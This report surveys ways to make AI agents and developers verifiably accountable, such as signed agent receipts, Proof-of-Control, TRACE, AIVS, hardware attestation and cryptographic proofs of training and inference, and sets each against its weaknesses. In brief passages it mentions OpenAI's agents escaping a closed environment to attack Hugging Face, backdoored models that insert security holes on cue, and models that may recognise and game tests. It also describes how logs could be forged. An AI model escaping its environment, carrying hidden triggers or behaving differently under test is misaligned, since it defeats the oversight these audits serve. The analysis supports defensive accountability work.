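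Medicine has tried something similar on a large scale. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish clinical trials unless the researchers registered them before enrolling patients. Ben Goldacre and colleagues later compared 67 trials in five leading journals with the plans the researchers had fixed beforehand. In 2019 they reported that 58 had departed from their plans seriously enough to need a correction. They sent the journals a letter about each of the 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The fixed plans made the departures easy to prove, but few people had checked for them, and many editors were not interested in the departures that were reported to them.

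### One payment by an agent, step by step

Most of the new proposals concern AI agents. Suppose a clinic manager wants an agent to pay a supplier's $4,200 invoice, and wants the clinic's auditor to be able to check the payment later. Two vendors' products together show how this could work, though no single product described here covers the whole process.

The manager first has to authorise the payment. In October 2026 the identity-verification company Proof launched x401, which lets a website find out from an agent whom it represents and what that person approved. The manager's phone shows her the supplier's name and the amount, and she signs both. The agent carries the signed terms to the bank, which checks her identity and signature without needing a ledger. If the agent changes the amount or the recipient, the signature no longer matches.

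Next, a program that sits between the agent and its tools decides whether to let the payment through. ALEETH (2026) describes a commercial product of this kind. Before each action, the program checks who is acting, on whose authority, for what purpose and with which tool, and it refuses anything that nobody has explicitly allowed. It then writes a signed receipt of its decision and adds the receipt to a hash chain. If it cannot write the receipt, the agent gets no result, much as browsers reject certificates that have not been logged.

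The program then timestamps the record through OpenTimestamps, a service that combines many hashes in a Merkle tree and puts the root on the Bitcoin blockchain. Six months later, the auditor checks the signature on the receipt and follows the hashes from the receipt to the blockchain. She can then tell that the receipt existed by a certain date and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the supplier delivered anything.

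She also compares the receipts with the clinic's bank statement. This is at least as important as checking the hashes, because the statement would show a payment that bypassed the program and left no receipt. Many of an agent's other actions, such as reading a patient's file, may leave no independent record to compare with the receipts.

There is little evidence that such a program works. ALEETH reports 20 runs in which an agent tried to post a message and to send a delete request, both without permission. The program refused all 40 attempts, and another 40 the next day when a larger model ran the agent. The company designed the scenario, ran it against a public practice website and announced the result itself. The runs repeated the same two kinds of request, so they provide little evidence that the program would stop an agent that looks for a way around its controls, as OpenAI's agents did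 when they escaped their closed environment.

### Proof-of-Control

The Advanced AI Society's Proof-of-Control standard aims to provide evidence that an agent stayed within the controls its operator gave it. The society introduced version 0.1 on 23 September 2026. Linux Foundation Decentralized Trust hosts the work as a community lab, and its launch notice lists six domains for the standard: provenance, privacy, portability, authorisation, identity and security. In the clinic's case, authorisation would presumably cover the manager's signed permission, and identity would cover who operates the agent.

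The launch notice does not mention a ledger or a blockchain, so it leaves open whether the standard requires one. It calls for evidence that any third party can verify without privileged access, which a witnessed log could provide without a blockchain. Readers might assume from the host's name that the standard uses a blockchain, since much of the software the host looks after is for blockchains.

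The standard's aim is limited because the operator decides what the controls are, and no choice of ledger would change that. If the clinic lets its agent email every patient, the agent can send all of them a wrong diagnosis and still have a perfect record of staying within its controls. Someone outside the clinic would have to judge whether the permission was reasonable. The promise that anyone can verify the evidence may also conflict with privacy, because the evidence might contain medical details. The clinic could publish hashes instead, but outsiders could then check much less.

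According to the notice, an open standard would let buyers, insurers and regulators exchange evidence and interpret it the same way. This is an advantage over logs in each company's own format, and it would give several overseers something to check. The notice invites such organisations to take part but names none that have adopted the standard. The standard's status as a community lab is not much of an endorsement either, because LF Decentralized Trust Labs describes a lab as a place where people can easily start work without creating a project.

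### TRACE

TRACE's evidence starts in the hardware. OPAQUE developed TRACE with Microsoft, the chipmakers AMD and Intel, and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi. OPAQUE sells confidential computing, which protects data even from the owner of the machine that processes them. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that OPAQUE had contributed the TRACE specification to the foundation.

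A TRACE record links the computing environment, the software, the policies in force, the sensitivity of the data and the tools the agent used. For the clinic, it might show that the agent ran the approved program under a rule against sending out patient files, and that it used the payment tool. The evidence relies on an attestation, which is a hardware-signed statement of what is running. An auditor would therefore rely partly on the chipmaker, rather than on the clinic alone as with an ordinary log.

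TRACE mostly combines existing standards. According to Infosecurity Magazine, EAT supplies the format for claims, while RATS defines who produces, checks and relies on the evidence. TRACE uses SCITT, an IETF draft for append-only logs of signed statements, to anchor records in a transparency ledger. SCITT is more like Certificate Transparency than Bitcoin. Such a log would help outsiders notice if an operator replaced one record with another, but the hardware produces the evidence before it is logged.

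It is unclear who hosts the technical work. The Linux Foundation announcement, as PR Newswire distributed it, names the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group. Infosecurity Magazine originally reported the same, but later added a correction saying it had learned that the statements from the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE no longer mentioned the coalition. The magazine gives no reason for the change. The claim remains in the PR Newswire copy but is best treated as withdrawn. The correction does not affect the Linux Foundation's role in governing the specification.

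The Linux Foundation also reports nearly 135,000 downloads of TRACE's software in the ten weeks after its introduction in June. Automated systems often download the same package many times, so the count shows some interest among programmers but not how many organisations use the software. The announcement names the five organisations that developed TRACE, but no customer that relies on it. Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute both train AI models, but neither is said to use TRACE for that.

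OPAQUE argues that the attack on Hugging Face shows the need for such evidence, because written policies and sandbox settings do not prove which controls stayed in force. The argument is sound, but TRACE would have helped only if OpenAI had run it during its internal test and given the records to someone outside the company.

### AIVS

The Agentic Integrity Verification Standard, or AIVS, does without a blockchain altogether. Stone (2026), in *AIVS*, describes a single file that contains the log of an agent's session, a fingerprint of the log, a public key and a small program that checks them. The recipient can run the program offline. The log is a hash chain in which the hash of row *k* is

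hₖ = H(row number, session, type of action, tool, cost, time, hₖ₋₁)

This leaves out the tool's inputs and outputs. When the clinic's agent pays the supplier, the supplier's name is an input. Someone could change that name a month later, and the program would still report that the log was intact.

Stone deliberately left inputs and outputs out of the hash chain so that operators could shorten long outputs and remove passwords without breaking it. But each row could include a hash of the inputs, taken after passwords are removed, and a hash of the full output. The operator could then shorten the stored output, and anyone with the full version could still check it against the hash. The draft also wrongly claims that storing a piece of JavaScript cryptographically proves exactly what code the agent ran. The code is stored among the inputs, which the chain doesn't protect.

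The signature is also optional. Without one, a forger can change even the protected fields and recalculate all the later hashes. One of the draft's verification steps checks the rows against each other, and another checks the signature on a stored fingerprint of the whole session, but neither recalculates that fingerprint from the rows to confirm that it matches. A forger could therefore attach an old, valid signature to a new log and pass both steps, unless the checking program adds this comparison.

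A dishonest operator who supplies both a log and the program that checks it could make the program always report success. The draft allows businesses to use a separately distributed program instead, and any auditor would be wise to do so.

Stone acknowledges other limits. An agent that controls its own log can invent a false but consistent history from the start, so the draft recommends that a separate process do the logging. The times and the public key are the operator's own claims. An auditor who wants to rely on an AIVS file therefore needs independent evidence, such as a timestamp from a trusted clock or a key that she knows belongs to the clinic, though she doesn't need a blockchain.

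AIVS is an individual submission to the IETF, which has not adopted it as a standard. Anyone can make such a submission. The table compares the status of all three designs.

| | Proof-of-Control | TRACE | AIVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in autumn 2026 | Version 0.1, in a community lab | Open specification, contributed to the Linux Foundation in August | Draft 01 of an individual submission, which expires in March 2027 |
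| Main evidence | Tamper-evident records made as the agent acts | Hardware attestation | A hash chain, with an optional signature |
| Role of a ledger | The launch notice mentions none | Can anchor records in a transparency ledger | None needed |
| Adopters named | None | None, apart from the organisations that developed it | None, apart from the reference software |
| Frontier developers named as using it in training or internal testing | None | None | None |

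The last row matters most for frontier development. All three designs are for agents in operation, and a frontier developer could use them for the agents it runs internally. But outsiders would not learn from them what data a new model was trained on, which dangerous abilities the developer tested for, or whether it kept its promise to delay a release.

### What researchers have tested

The research literature contains more proposals than tests. Naserameri and Rilling (2026), in *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution*, systematically reviewed work on blockchains and AI, mainly to learn whether blockchains could make AI tools for maintaining software more trustworthy. They kept 44 of the 603 papers their search found and added another 52 by following citations.

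The reviewers examined 49 papers on how blockchains might make AI more trustworthy. Of these, 25 were surveys of other work, 10 were conceptual and 14 reported empirical results, typically from prototypes or controlled experiments. Elsewhere the reviewers count 19 empirical papers, apparently among the same 49, so the figures are approximate. On either count, fewer than half of the papers tested anything, and the reviewers found few tests in real use. Health care and networks of connected devices were the most common applications, with 16 papers each.

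Only one of the 49 papers dealt with oracles or trusted data feeds, although a ledger full of false entries is useless, however secure it is. Three involved large language models and explicitly aimed to make AI easier to trace or explain. In an overlapping group of 50 papers, 24 addressed security and only five addressed accountability. The review highlights only six recent studies of blockchains for AI-assisted software work.

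Naserameri and Rilling conclude that blockchains increase trust by ensuring unchangeable data, transparent models and accountability throughout a system's life. Their evidence supports the claim about data much better than the other two. A ledger can preserve the hash of a model that nobody outside the company may inspect, but this does not make the model more transparent.

Allen and colleagues, whose much broader survey also covers secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, conclude more cautiously that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". But they expect safeguards built into models to become inadequate as agents gain access to more computer systems, and they think ways of verifying what a program actually ran could help. This is a reason to develop designs like TRACE, whether or not they use a blockchain.

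They also want developers of decentralised AI to compare their systems' costs directly with those of centralised alternatives, instead of only showing that the systems can work. Researchers could test audit records in a similar way. They could secretly alter some log entries and leave others out, then give one group of auditors ordinary signed logs, another group witnessed logs and a third group logs anchored on a blockchain. Comparing how many problems each group found, and at what cost, would reveal more about the value of a ledger than building another prototype.

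## How a developer could prove which computation was run

Suppose the laboratory's ledger contains the entries "model M succeeded at 12 tasks out of 100" and "the laboratory trained M on dataset D". Both may be false even though nobody has changed them. The laboratory could have given the tasks to a weaker model, or trained M on extra data that it never declared. Customers of AI companies have a similar problem. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, point out that a provider can quietly serve a smaller or more heavily compressed model than it advertises, because the customer sees only the answers.

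A developer could back up ledger entries about its computations in three ways: the hardware can sign a statement of what it ran, another party can repeat some of the work, or the developer can produce a mathematical proof. With any of these methods, checking an answer requires the prompt, the answer and a commitment to the model's weights. Checking training also requires commitments to the data and the training program. The methods differ in how much extra computing they need and whom outsiders have to trust.

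### Statements signed by the hardware

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that protects a program from the machine's owner and can attest to which program it is running. TRACE uses these environments for AI agents, and the laboratory could also use them for its 100 tasks.

The chipmaker builds a secret signing key into each chip. When the protected environment starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads and signs the hash, so an auditor can check that the software is the agreed test program. The program then hashes the model's weights, gives the model the tasks, and signs the answers together with that hash, using a key that never leaves the environment. The auditor receives the answers and a series of signatures that lead back to the chipmaker. She doesn't need to see the weights, but she has to trust the chipmaker and assume nobody has broken the protection.

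*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured how much the protection slows a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips by running the same work with it on and off. Well-configured models answered prompts about 1–3% more slowly with the protection on. The largest model tested had 397 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights. Training slowed by 10–13% for models with about 41 and 43 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid both work for Confidential.ai, whose business gives it an interest in low figures. But *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and Mettaz, 2025), a study led from ETH Zurich, found a slowdown of only 4–8% on the older H100 chip.

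The chips calculate as fast as before, and nearly all the delay comes from encrypting what they send and receive. With the protection on, the server's ordinary processor needs 15.7 microseconds to send an AI chip one instruction, compared with 3.45 without it. In a synthetic test that imitated a language model, each step required about 181 instructions. When the processor sent them one at a time, a step took 6.4 milliseconds with the protection on and 2.6 with it off. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the instructions into one package, a step took 2.59 milliseconds with the protection on and 2.50 with it off. This is why some badly configured systems lose 30–40% of their speed and well-configured ones lose almost nothing. Training cannot avoid the delay so easily, because the chips constantly exchange results. A frontier training run also uses thousands of servers, and Asad and Grunseid did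 not measure traffic between servers, so 10–13% may underestimate the slowdown for such a run.

They also assumed the protection worked and measured only its overhead. Researchers with physical access to the machines have defeated such protections. This weakness matters more for accountability than for the usual purpose, which is to stop a cloud provider from reading its customers' data. A developer that owns its data centres has physical access, plenty of time and possibly a reason to fake a test result. The method is more convincing when the developer rents its chips, because the developer would need the cloud company's help to tamper with them. It is least convincing for Google, which designs many of its own AI chips, because an auditor who relied on the chipmaker would be relying on the developer's parent company.

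The owner may also be able to cheat without opening the machine. Allen and colleagues describe rollback attacks, in which the operator interrupts a protected program and restores an earlier state, erasing everything the program has stored since. For example, the test program might count how often the laboratory has run the 100 tasks, so that the laboratory cannot secretly repeat the test until it likes the score. The laboratory could run the test, score 40, restore the earlier state and try again with the counter back at zero.

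One remedy is for protected machines in several places to keep the count together, or for the program to post it on a blockchain before each run. A ledger would directly strengthen the evidence here because it would preserve a count that the laboratory wants the program to lose. However, Allen and colleagues cite research showing that designs combining protected hardware with a blockchain often have flaws, and that correct designs may be much slower.

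### Repeating part of the work

An auditor who does not want to rely on a chipmaker can repeat the computation. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed a way to do this for training, called proof-of-learning. The developer saves the model's weights at regular intervals, along with a record of the data and settings used in between. The auditor loads one of these checkpoints, repeats the training up to the next one, and compares the result with the developer's. Other researchers soon showed how to forge the records that early versions of proof-of-learning relied on.

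Repeating an entire frontier training run would cost as much as the run itself, so the auditor would check only a sample. Suppose the laboratory divides its training run into 10,000 segments, and 50 of them are false because it used data that it did not declare. It puts the Merkle root of all the checkpoints on a ledger, and only then does the auditor choose *n* segments at random. Each check has a 99.5% chance of missing the false segments, so the chance that she finds at least one is approximately

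P = 1 − (1 − 50/10,000)ⁿ

This is about 40% for 100 segments and about 92% for 500. To reach 99% she would have to check roughly 900.

The example training run used 20,000 chips for 60 days, or 28.8 million chip-hours. Repeating 500 of its 10,000 segments would take 1.44 million chip-hours, equivalent to running 1,000 chips for 60 days. A well-funded regulator could afford that, especially if the developer had to pay. The developer would also have to store the checkpoints. For a model with a trillion parameters, each checkpoint could take up more than ten terabytes.

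Random sampling works best against a developer who has to falsify many segments. If only one segment is false, 500 random checks find it 5% of the time, and a developer who wants to plant a hidden behaviour might not need many. The auditor can improve her chances by also checking segments in which the weights changed unusually fast, as Jia and colleagues suggested. The developer could evade those checks by spreading the change over many segments, but the random checks would then be more likely to find a false one.

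The laboratory has to commit to its records before the auditor chooses which segments to check. If it knew which segments the auditor would pick, it could make those accurate and falsify the rest. A witnessed log would be enough to prove that the commitment came first.

In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a larger scheme for governments to check whether big training runs followed agreed rules. AI chips would occasionally save a hash of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep records of their training. Inspectors would collect the hashes from a sample of chips, ask the developer which training run had produced each hash, and repeat parts of that run. They would also track chips from the factory onwards to know which ones to inspect. Unlike proof-of-learning, the scheme gives inspectors some evidence that does not come from the developer's own files. But chipmakers would have to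 change their products and governments would have to keep count of the chips, so it would take much longer to introduce than an audit of one company's records.

### Why honest computers can disagree

The comparison at the end of each check is difficult because two computers can run the same program correctly and get slightly different results. AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after every operation, so the order of additions can change the answer. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds them in that order, it gets 1.004 after each addition and rounds it to 1.00 both times, so the answer is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, then 1.008, which it rounds to 1.01.

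*OPEN-1B* (2026) explains that an AI chip may split a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combine the partial results in a pattern specific to that hardware, while an ordinary processor adds from one end to the other. Training repeats such sums, and each step starts from the last step's result, so small differences caused by the order of addition can grow.

The auditor can accept any result that is close enough, but a dishonest developer could then cheat within that margin. Allen and colleagues note that two models can have very similar weights and still behave differently. The alternative is to make the computation exactly repeatable, which several groups have recently done for fairly small models.

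*ReplayAudit* (2026) tests an exact method on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. The method uses deterministic floating-point arithmetic, which makes training about 9–13% slower. It repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every result matched bit for bit. It also raised no false alarms in 15,000 trials on honest records. However, the runs were short, with the largest model training for about 27 minutes (300 steps at 5.48 seconds each), while a frontier run can use tens of thousands of chips for months.

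*OPEN-1B* describes a small language model whose entire initial training outsiders can check one step at a time. Its checking tool works on Nvidia's AI chips, ordinary processors and Apple's computers, so an auditor doesn't need the same hardware as the developer. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) instead leave the developer's training unchanged. They worked out how several generations of Nvidia chips round and order their sums, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications exactly. This doesn't slow the developer down, but someone has to repeat the analysis for each new kind of chip.

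These results show that it is possible in principle to check a model's weights against the process that produced them, if the developer records the random choices made in training and controls the rounding. Most developers today do neither, so the check is infeasible for their models. The results contradict Allen and colleagues, who write that randomness in most training makes the check infeasible even in principle, though elsewhere in the same survey they describe methods that avoid the problem. Nobody has shown that exact repetition works across the thousands of chips in a frontier run, where machines break down and the developer has to move work between them.

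### Settling a dispute and checking answers

If two parties have each run the same computation and disagree about the result, a referee can find out who is wrong without repeating all of it. Allen and colleagues call this the optimistic approach, because everyone accepts a result unless somebody disputes it. Suppose two data centres have run the same 10,000 segments, and both have committed to the state of the model after each one. The referee asks both for the state after segment 5,000. If their answers match, the error came later. Otherwise, it came in that segment or an earlier one. The referee keeps halving the range in this way, finds the first segment on which they disagree after at most 14 questions, and repeats only that segment.

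Some blockchains already settle disputes over simple programs this way, with a smart contract as the referee and a deposit that the loser forfeits. This method has been hard to extend to AI because the smart contract would have to repeat operations much too large for it. Verde, a system for training and running AI models, uses referees that can carry out big matrix multiplications, and fixes the order of floating-point operations so that honest parties get the same result. In practice, the referee would have to be something like a regulator with its own computers. The auditor needs to trust only that at least one party is honest and willing to repeat the whole computation, but repeating a long training run is expensive.

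A model's answers are easier to check than its training, because each answer takes only seconds to repeat. A language model calculates probabilities for the next token (a word or part of a word) and uses a random number to pick one, so an honest provider can give different answers to the same prompt. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the provider and the checker use the same random numbers. If the provider ran the promised model, most tokens should match despite small rounding differences. *DiFR* reports that this method can detect subtle errors in a provider's model setup. It does not test speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts text that a larger one verifies. The checker also needs the model's weights, which a company with a closed model would probably share only with a regulator or a trusted evaluator.

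*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a way to check a model's answers without having all its weights. The provider commits to every intermediate number in the calculation. The checker then picks a random output and follows a path back through the network to the input, and the provider reveals the numbers and weights along that path. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes 12.44 milliseconds, and the provider reveals about 3.4 megabytes of data. According to Allen and colleagues, such checks are good at catching a provider that substitutes another model, because models that behave differently also have different intermediate numbers. They are weaker against a provider that invents numbers, since a single path may miss the false ones.

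### How a mathematical proof works

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that the model behind a published commitment gave a certain answer to a certain prompt, while keeping the weights secret. Outsiders could check the proof without trusting a chipmaker or repeating the computation, but they would have to trust that the cryptography is sound and that the checking software has no serious mistakes.

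Such proofs are possible because checking a calculation can be much easier than doing it. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose the laboratory claims that

A = [1 2; 3 4], B = [5 6; 7 8], A × B = [19 22; 43 51]

where a semicolon starts a new row. The last number should be 50. Instead of redoing the multiplication, the auditor picks a random list of numbers, say *r* = (1, 2), and calculates

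A × (B × r) = A × (17, 23) = (63, 143)

She then multiplies the claimed answer by *r* and gets (63, 145). The two results differ, so the claim is false. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this check needs about 300 million multiplications, whereas the direct method needs a trillion. If the auditor chooses each number in *r* from about two billion possibilities and does the arithmetic modulo a prime number of that size, a false answer has at most about a one in two billion chance of passing. This holds even if only one entry is wrong, an error that a random sample could easily miss.

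The auditor in this example has to read both matrices, but the systems described below avoid that by combining commitments with a related technique called the sumcheck protocol. Xia and colleagues explain that the protocol reduces a claim about a sum of 2ⁿ terms to *n* short rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. For steps that are not simple sums and products, the developer proves that each pair of inputs and outputs appears in a fixed table. Extra random values hide the weights.

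Producing the proof takes far more computing resources than checking it. The developer has to convert the model's numbers into integers, then account for and commit to every intermediate result. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a single step of fine-tuning for a model with 7 billion parameters used about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. The work fits on one 80-gigabyte chip only because the software handles one layer of the network at a time. *NanoZK* (2026) also divides the work by layer, but proves each layer separately so that several computers can work in parallel. A hash ties each layer's output to the next layer's input.

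### How large a model developers can prove

In 2024, the zkLLM system proved a calculation by a model with 13 billion parameters in 803 seconds. Two systems from 2026 are faster and handle larger models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a calculation on 4,096 tokens by the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B in 92.5 seconds on a single AI chip. Solberg also describes FlashProve, a system from Anthropic that proved answers by Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, with about 16 billion active for each token. The figures in the table come from different chips and tasks, so they are only roughly comparable.

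| System | What one proof covers | Parameters | Proving time | Proof size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Xia and colleagues |
| Sable | A prompt and its whole reply, 4,096 tokens in total | 32 billion | 92.5 s | 134.8 MiB | Solberg |
| FlashProve | By default, one token that follows a text of 1,024 tokens | 400.7 billion | About 9 s on average, in batches of 24 | About 18.8 MB | Solberg |
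| VeriLoRA | One step of fine-tuning | 3–13 billion | 122–249 s | Not given | Xia and colleagues |

FlashProve shows that size alone no longer rules out proofs for large models, though by default it proves very little of each answer. The comparison also comes from a competitor. Frontier developers do not generally publish the sizes of their closed models, so outsiders cannot say exactly how much further proof systems must scale to handle them. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak the weights of a closed model, so Sable suits open-weight models, whose weights are already public.

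A Sable proof takes 41–50 times as long as the calculation and costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens. A company that had to prove every answer would need dozens of times more computing power. But it could commit to all its answers and then prove one in 1,000, chosen by an auditor, which would add about 5% to its computation. If 0.5% of the answers came from the wrong model, 500 such proofs would have about a 92% chance of revealing this, the same as for the training segments.

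The proof applies only to the model after its conversion to integers, and the converted model can behave differently from the original. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B prefers the same next token as the original only 86.3% of the time. If each token were independent, ten in a row would match 23% of the time. The converted model isn't necessarily much worse. Solberg found that converted versions of two related models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. But a developer relying on the proof would have to test and sell the converted model rather than the original.

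### The gap for training

Proofs of training are much further from practical use. The fine-tuning steps in the table took about 1,000 times as long to prove as to run, and they changed only a small add-on to the model. If the same factor applied to the example of 20,000 chips for 60 days, the proof would need

28.8 million × 1,000 = 28.8 billion chip-hours

If the 20,000 chips were H100s, the proof would take 75 days on all of the world's AI compute, which Epoch AI estimates at around 16 million H100 equivalents. Proving full training would probably take even more compute, because every parameter changes at each step.

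An earlier generation of proofs that cover complete training steps handled only very small models. The largest was an image-recognition network with 10.1 million parameters. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a system called Kaizen needed 882 seconds to prove each step of that network's training. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Llama 4 Maverick has about 40,000 times as many parameters.

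Proving times vary a lot with the design. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) cites another system, zkDL, that proved a training step for a network of about the same size in under a second. Even if proving time grew only in proportion to the number of parameters, proving a step for a model as large as Maverick could take 11 hours, and frontier training uses much more data per step. *A Framework* also warns that even when such proofs hide the data, they generally reveal the training method, which companies treat as a trade secret.

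Allen and colleagues consider a scheme in which developers would lose a deposit unless they proved that they had trained a model as its community had decided. They similarly conclude that existing tools for verifying training "lag far behind what would be required" for the most advanced models. Exactly repeating sampled segments of a training run looks more realistic for frontier models, as long as an auditor can see the weights and data.

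Liang and colleagues avoid most of the computation by having the developer prove how the finished model performs instead of how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the developer proves the score. In the laboratory's case, the auditor could pick the 100 tasks after the commitment, so the laboratory could not train the model to do badly on those tasks. Much of this protection comes from the order of events, which would also be valuable with hardware attestation.

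For a model with 13 billion parameters, Liang and colleagues estimate a proving time of 131 seconds for a text of 512 tokens, plus a one-time commitment to the weights. They timed the main operations separately on artificial data and added up the results, so the estimate covers only those operations and falls short of a complete audit of a working model. A test of hacking ability would take longer to prove, because the model may write many thousands of tokens while it tries to break into a system.

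### What a correct computation leaves open

If the laboratory could prove beyond doubt that model M succeeded at 12 tasks out of 100, the auditor would know that the laboratory ran the test it described. She would still not know whether M would have succeeded at 40 with better tools or clearer instructions, and somebody would still have to judge whether the tasks were a good test of hacking ability.

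Similarly, a proof of training does not show that a model is safe. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained models to insert security holes on cue. A proof of that training would have been valid even though the models were dangerous. *ReplayAudit* treats poisoned data that the trainer has already committed to as a negative control, meaning a case that its checks are not expected to flag, because repeating the training with the same data produces the same poisoned model.

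Secrecy can make this worse, because a proof that hides the data also hides the examples that might have made an auditor suspicious. A system called ZkAudit partly solves this by letting the auditor ask questions about the committed data and weights, such as whether the data include a particular virus genome. The developer answers each question with a proof. But the auditor has to know what to ask. The network that Liang and colleagues list for ZkAudit was also small, with only 3.5 million parameters.

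A proof system can only check a rule that someone has defined precisely. A limit on computing power is easy to express as a calculation, but a rule that the model will not help a terrorist is hard to express that way. Liang and colleagues warn against reading their certificate as a broader guarantee that a model is safe. Allen and colleagues say that even people with full access to a model's weights have no generally effective way to detect hidden behaviours, although the teams with full access in the hidden-objective experiment did find the objective.

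These methods could still make human judgements more useful. If an evaluator examines a model and decides it is safe enough to release, hardware attestation could show that customers are getting the same model and not a later version that nobody outside the company has examined. It would not show whether the developer had also trained another model without declaring it.

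## False and missing entries, tested on the 2026 agent incidents

A developer that wants to hide a bad test result can enter a false figure, leave the test out, or keep the result secret and give a respectable reason. These are all easier than altering a ledger, and hash chains and witnesses don't address any of them. There are partial remedies. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, gives some idea of how much they would help in practice.

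### False entries

A ledger cannot verify whether its entries are true, which is known as the oracle problem. The best remedy is for someone other than the laboratory to take the measurement and sign it.

In 2013, for example, researchers from West Virginia University measured the exhaust of two Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads. One emitted up to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, although both models had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen had programmed its cars to detect the test and to clean their exhaust properly only during it. The official results were genuine records of what the test equipment had measured, so storing them on a blockchain would not have revealed the cheating.

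An AI evaluator could take the researchers' role by running the 100 tasks itself and signing the score with its own key. Suppose the laboratory would report a wrong score 5% of the time, and the evaluator would too, through error or pressure. If they measure independently, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. If the evaluator copies the score from the laboratory's log, the risk stays at 5% however many people sign the copied score.

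Independent measurement covers only what the instrument can detect. An electricity meter can show that a data centre ran at full power for 60 days, but not what it computed. A model might also recognise a test and behave differently during it, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests. The evaluator would then sign a score that is correct for the test but misleading about how the model behaves in use.

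### Missing entries

Numbering the entries is the easiest way to protect against gaps. If a log jumps from test 56 to test 58, an auditor can ask what happened to 57. But the laboratory could run a test without numbering it. Requiring the test program to get the next number from an outside server before it starts is safer, although the laboratory could still write and run its own version of the test.

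Undeclared training runs are harder to hide because they need so much computing power. Inspectors could compare what a developer's chips can do with what the developer says they did:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours − declared work − idle time

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which can supply 216 million chip-hours over 90 days. The developer declares 28.8 million for the training run in the earlier example, 130 million for answering customers, 32 million for experiments and 20 million when chips were idle or under repair. That leaves 5.2 million unexplained. If inspectors can measure total use only to within 5%, or 10.8 million chip-hours, they could not call the gap a discrepancy. They would notice a second training run of the same size, but the developer could fine-tune a model or test its hacking ability without being caught. The developer could also list some training as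 work for customers, so inspectors would need to compare the declaration with customers' bills.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors know how many chips there are. Shavit's scheme would track chips from the factory onwards. A registry of their owners and locations is one of the better uses for a shared ledger, because a chip, like a digital coin, should have only one owner at a time, and countries that distrust each other might not accept a registry that one of them controls. Even a good registry would miss many chips. Plan A's forecasters think 1.5% could stay hidden. If the world has the equivalent of 16 million H100s, that is 240,000, enough for twelve simultaneous training runs of 20,000 chips each.

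### Entries that nobody can publish

Some records should not go on a public ledger even if they are true and complete. A training method may be a trade secret, an agent's log may contain a patient's diagnosis, and a safety test may include the exact question that made a model explain how to grow a virus.

The usual remedy is to publish commitments and show the contents only to an inspector. With a Merkle tree, the laboratory can open one entry without revealing the others. The inspector needs to choose which entries to open, since the laboratory would pick the flattering ones. The public then has to trust the inspector, who may be unable to explain her verdict without revealing confidential contents. The timing of entries also reveals some information. If a developer that normally posts 20 entries a day suddenly posts 2,000, outsiders will guess that something has gone wrong.

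Personal data also raise a legal problem. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to have organisations erase data about them, with some exceptions. If a clinic's agent has written a patient's name on a public blockchain, nobody can erase it. Publishing a bare hash of the patient's name and date of birth hardly helps, because somebody who knows the name can find the date by trying the 36,500 or so dates in the past century.

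Adding a long random number to the data before hashing solves most of this, as it did for the laboratory's test result. To erase the record, the clinic deletes the data and the random number, leaving a string on the ledger that nobody can connect to the patient. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national privacy regulators, took a similar approach in draft guidelines in April 2025. It advised organisations to keep personal data off blockchains as a rule, and said that technical impossibility would not excuse a failure to erase it.

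But once the clinic has deleted the data, an auditor can no longer learn what the entry recorded. A developer might even welcome erasure requests that cover an embarrassing episode. The regulation lets organisations keep data they need for a legal obligation or claim, so a law requiring developers to keep safety logs for, say, five years would remove much of the conflict. A developer that keeps the same logs voluntarily has a weaker reason to refuse erasure requests.

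### TradeLens

In 2018 the Danish carrier Maersk and IBM launched TradeLens, a large-scale permissioned ledger for tracking shipping containers. A shipment can involve an exporter, a haulier, two ports, two customs offices and a carrier, each with its own paperwork. TradeLens was supposed to give them all the same up-to-date record.

Maersk and IBM announced in November 2022 that they would close TradeLens, and it went offline early the next year. Maersk said the platform was workable but lacked the full industry cooperation it needed to support itself commercially. Rival carriers had been wary from the start. In 2018 the head of Hapag-Lloyd, a German competitor, objected that a platform controlled by Maersk and IBM could not be a platform for the whole industry. Hapag-Lloyd and several other large carriers agreed to join in 2019, but this was not enough.

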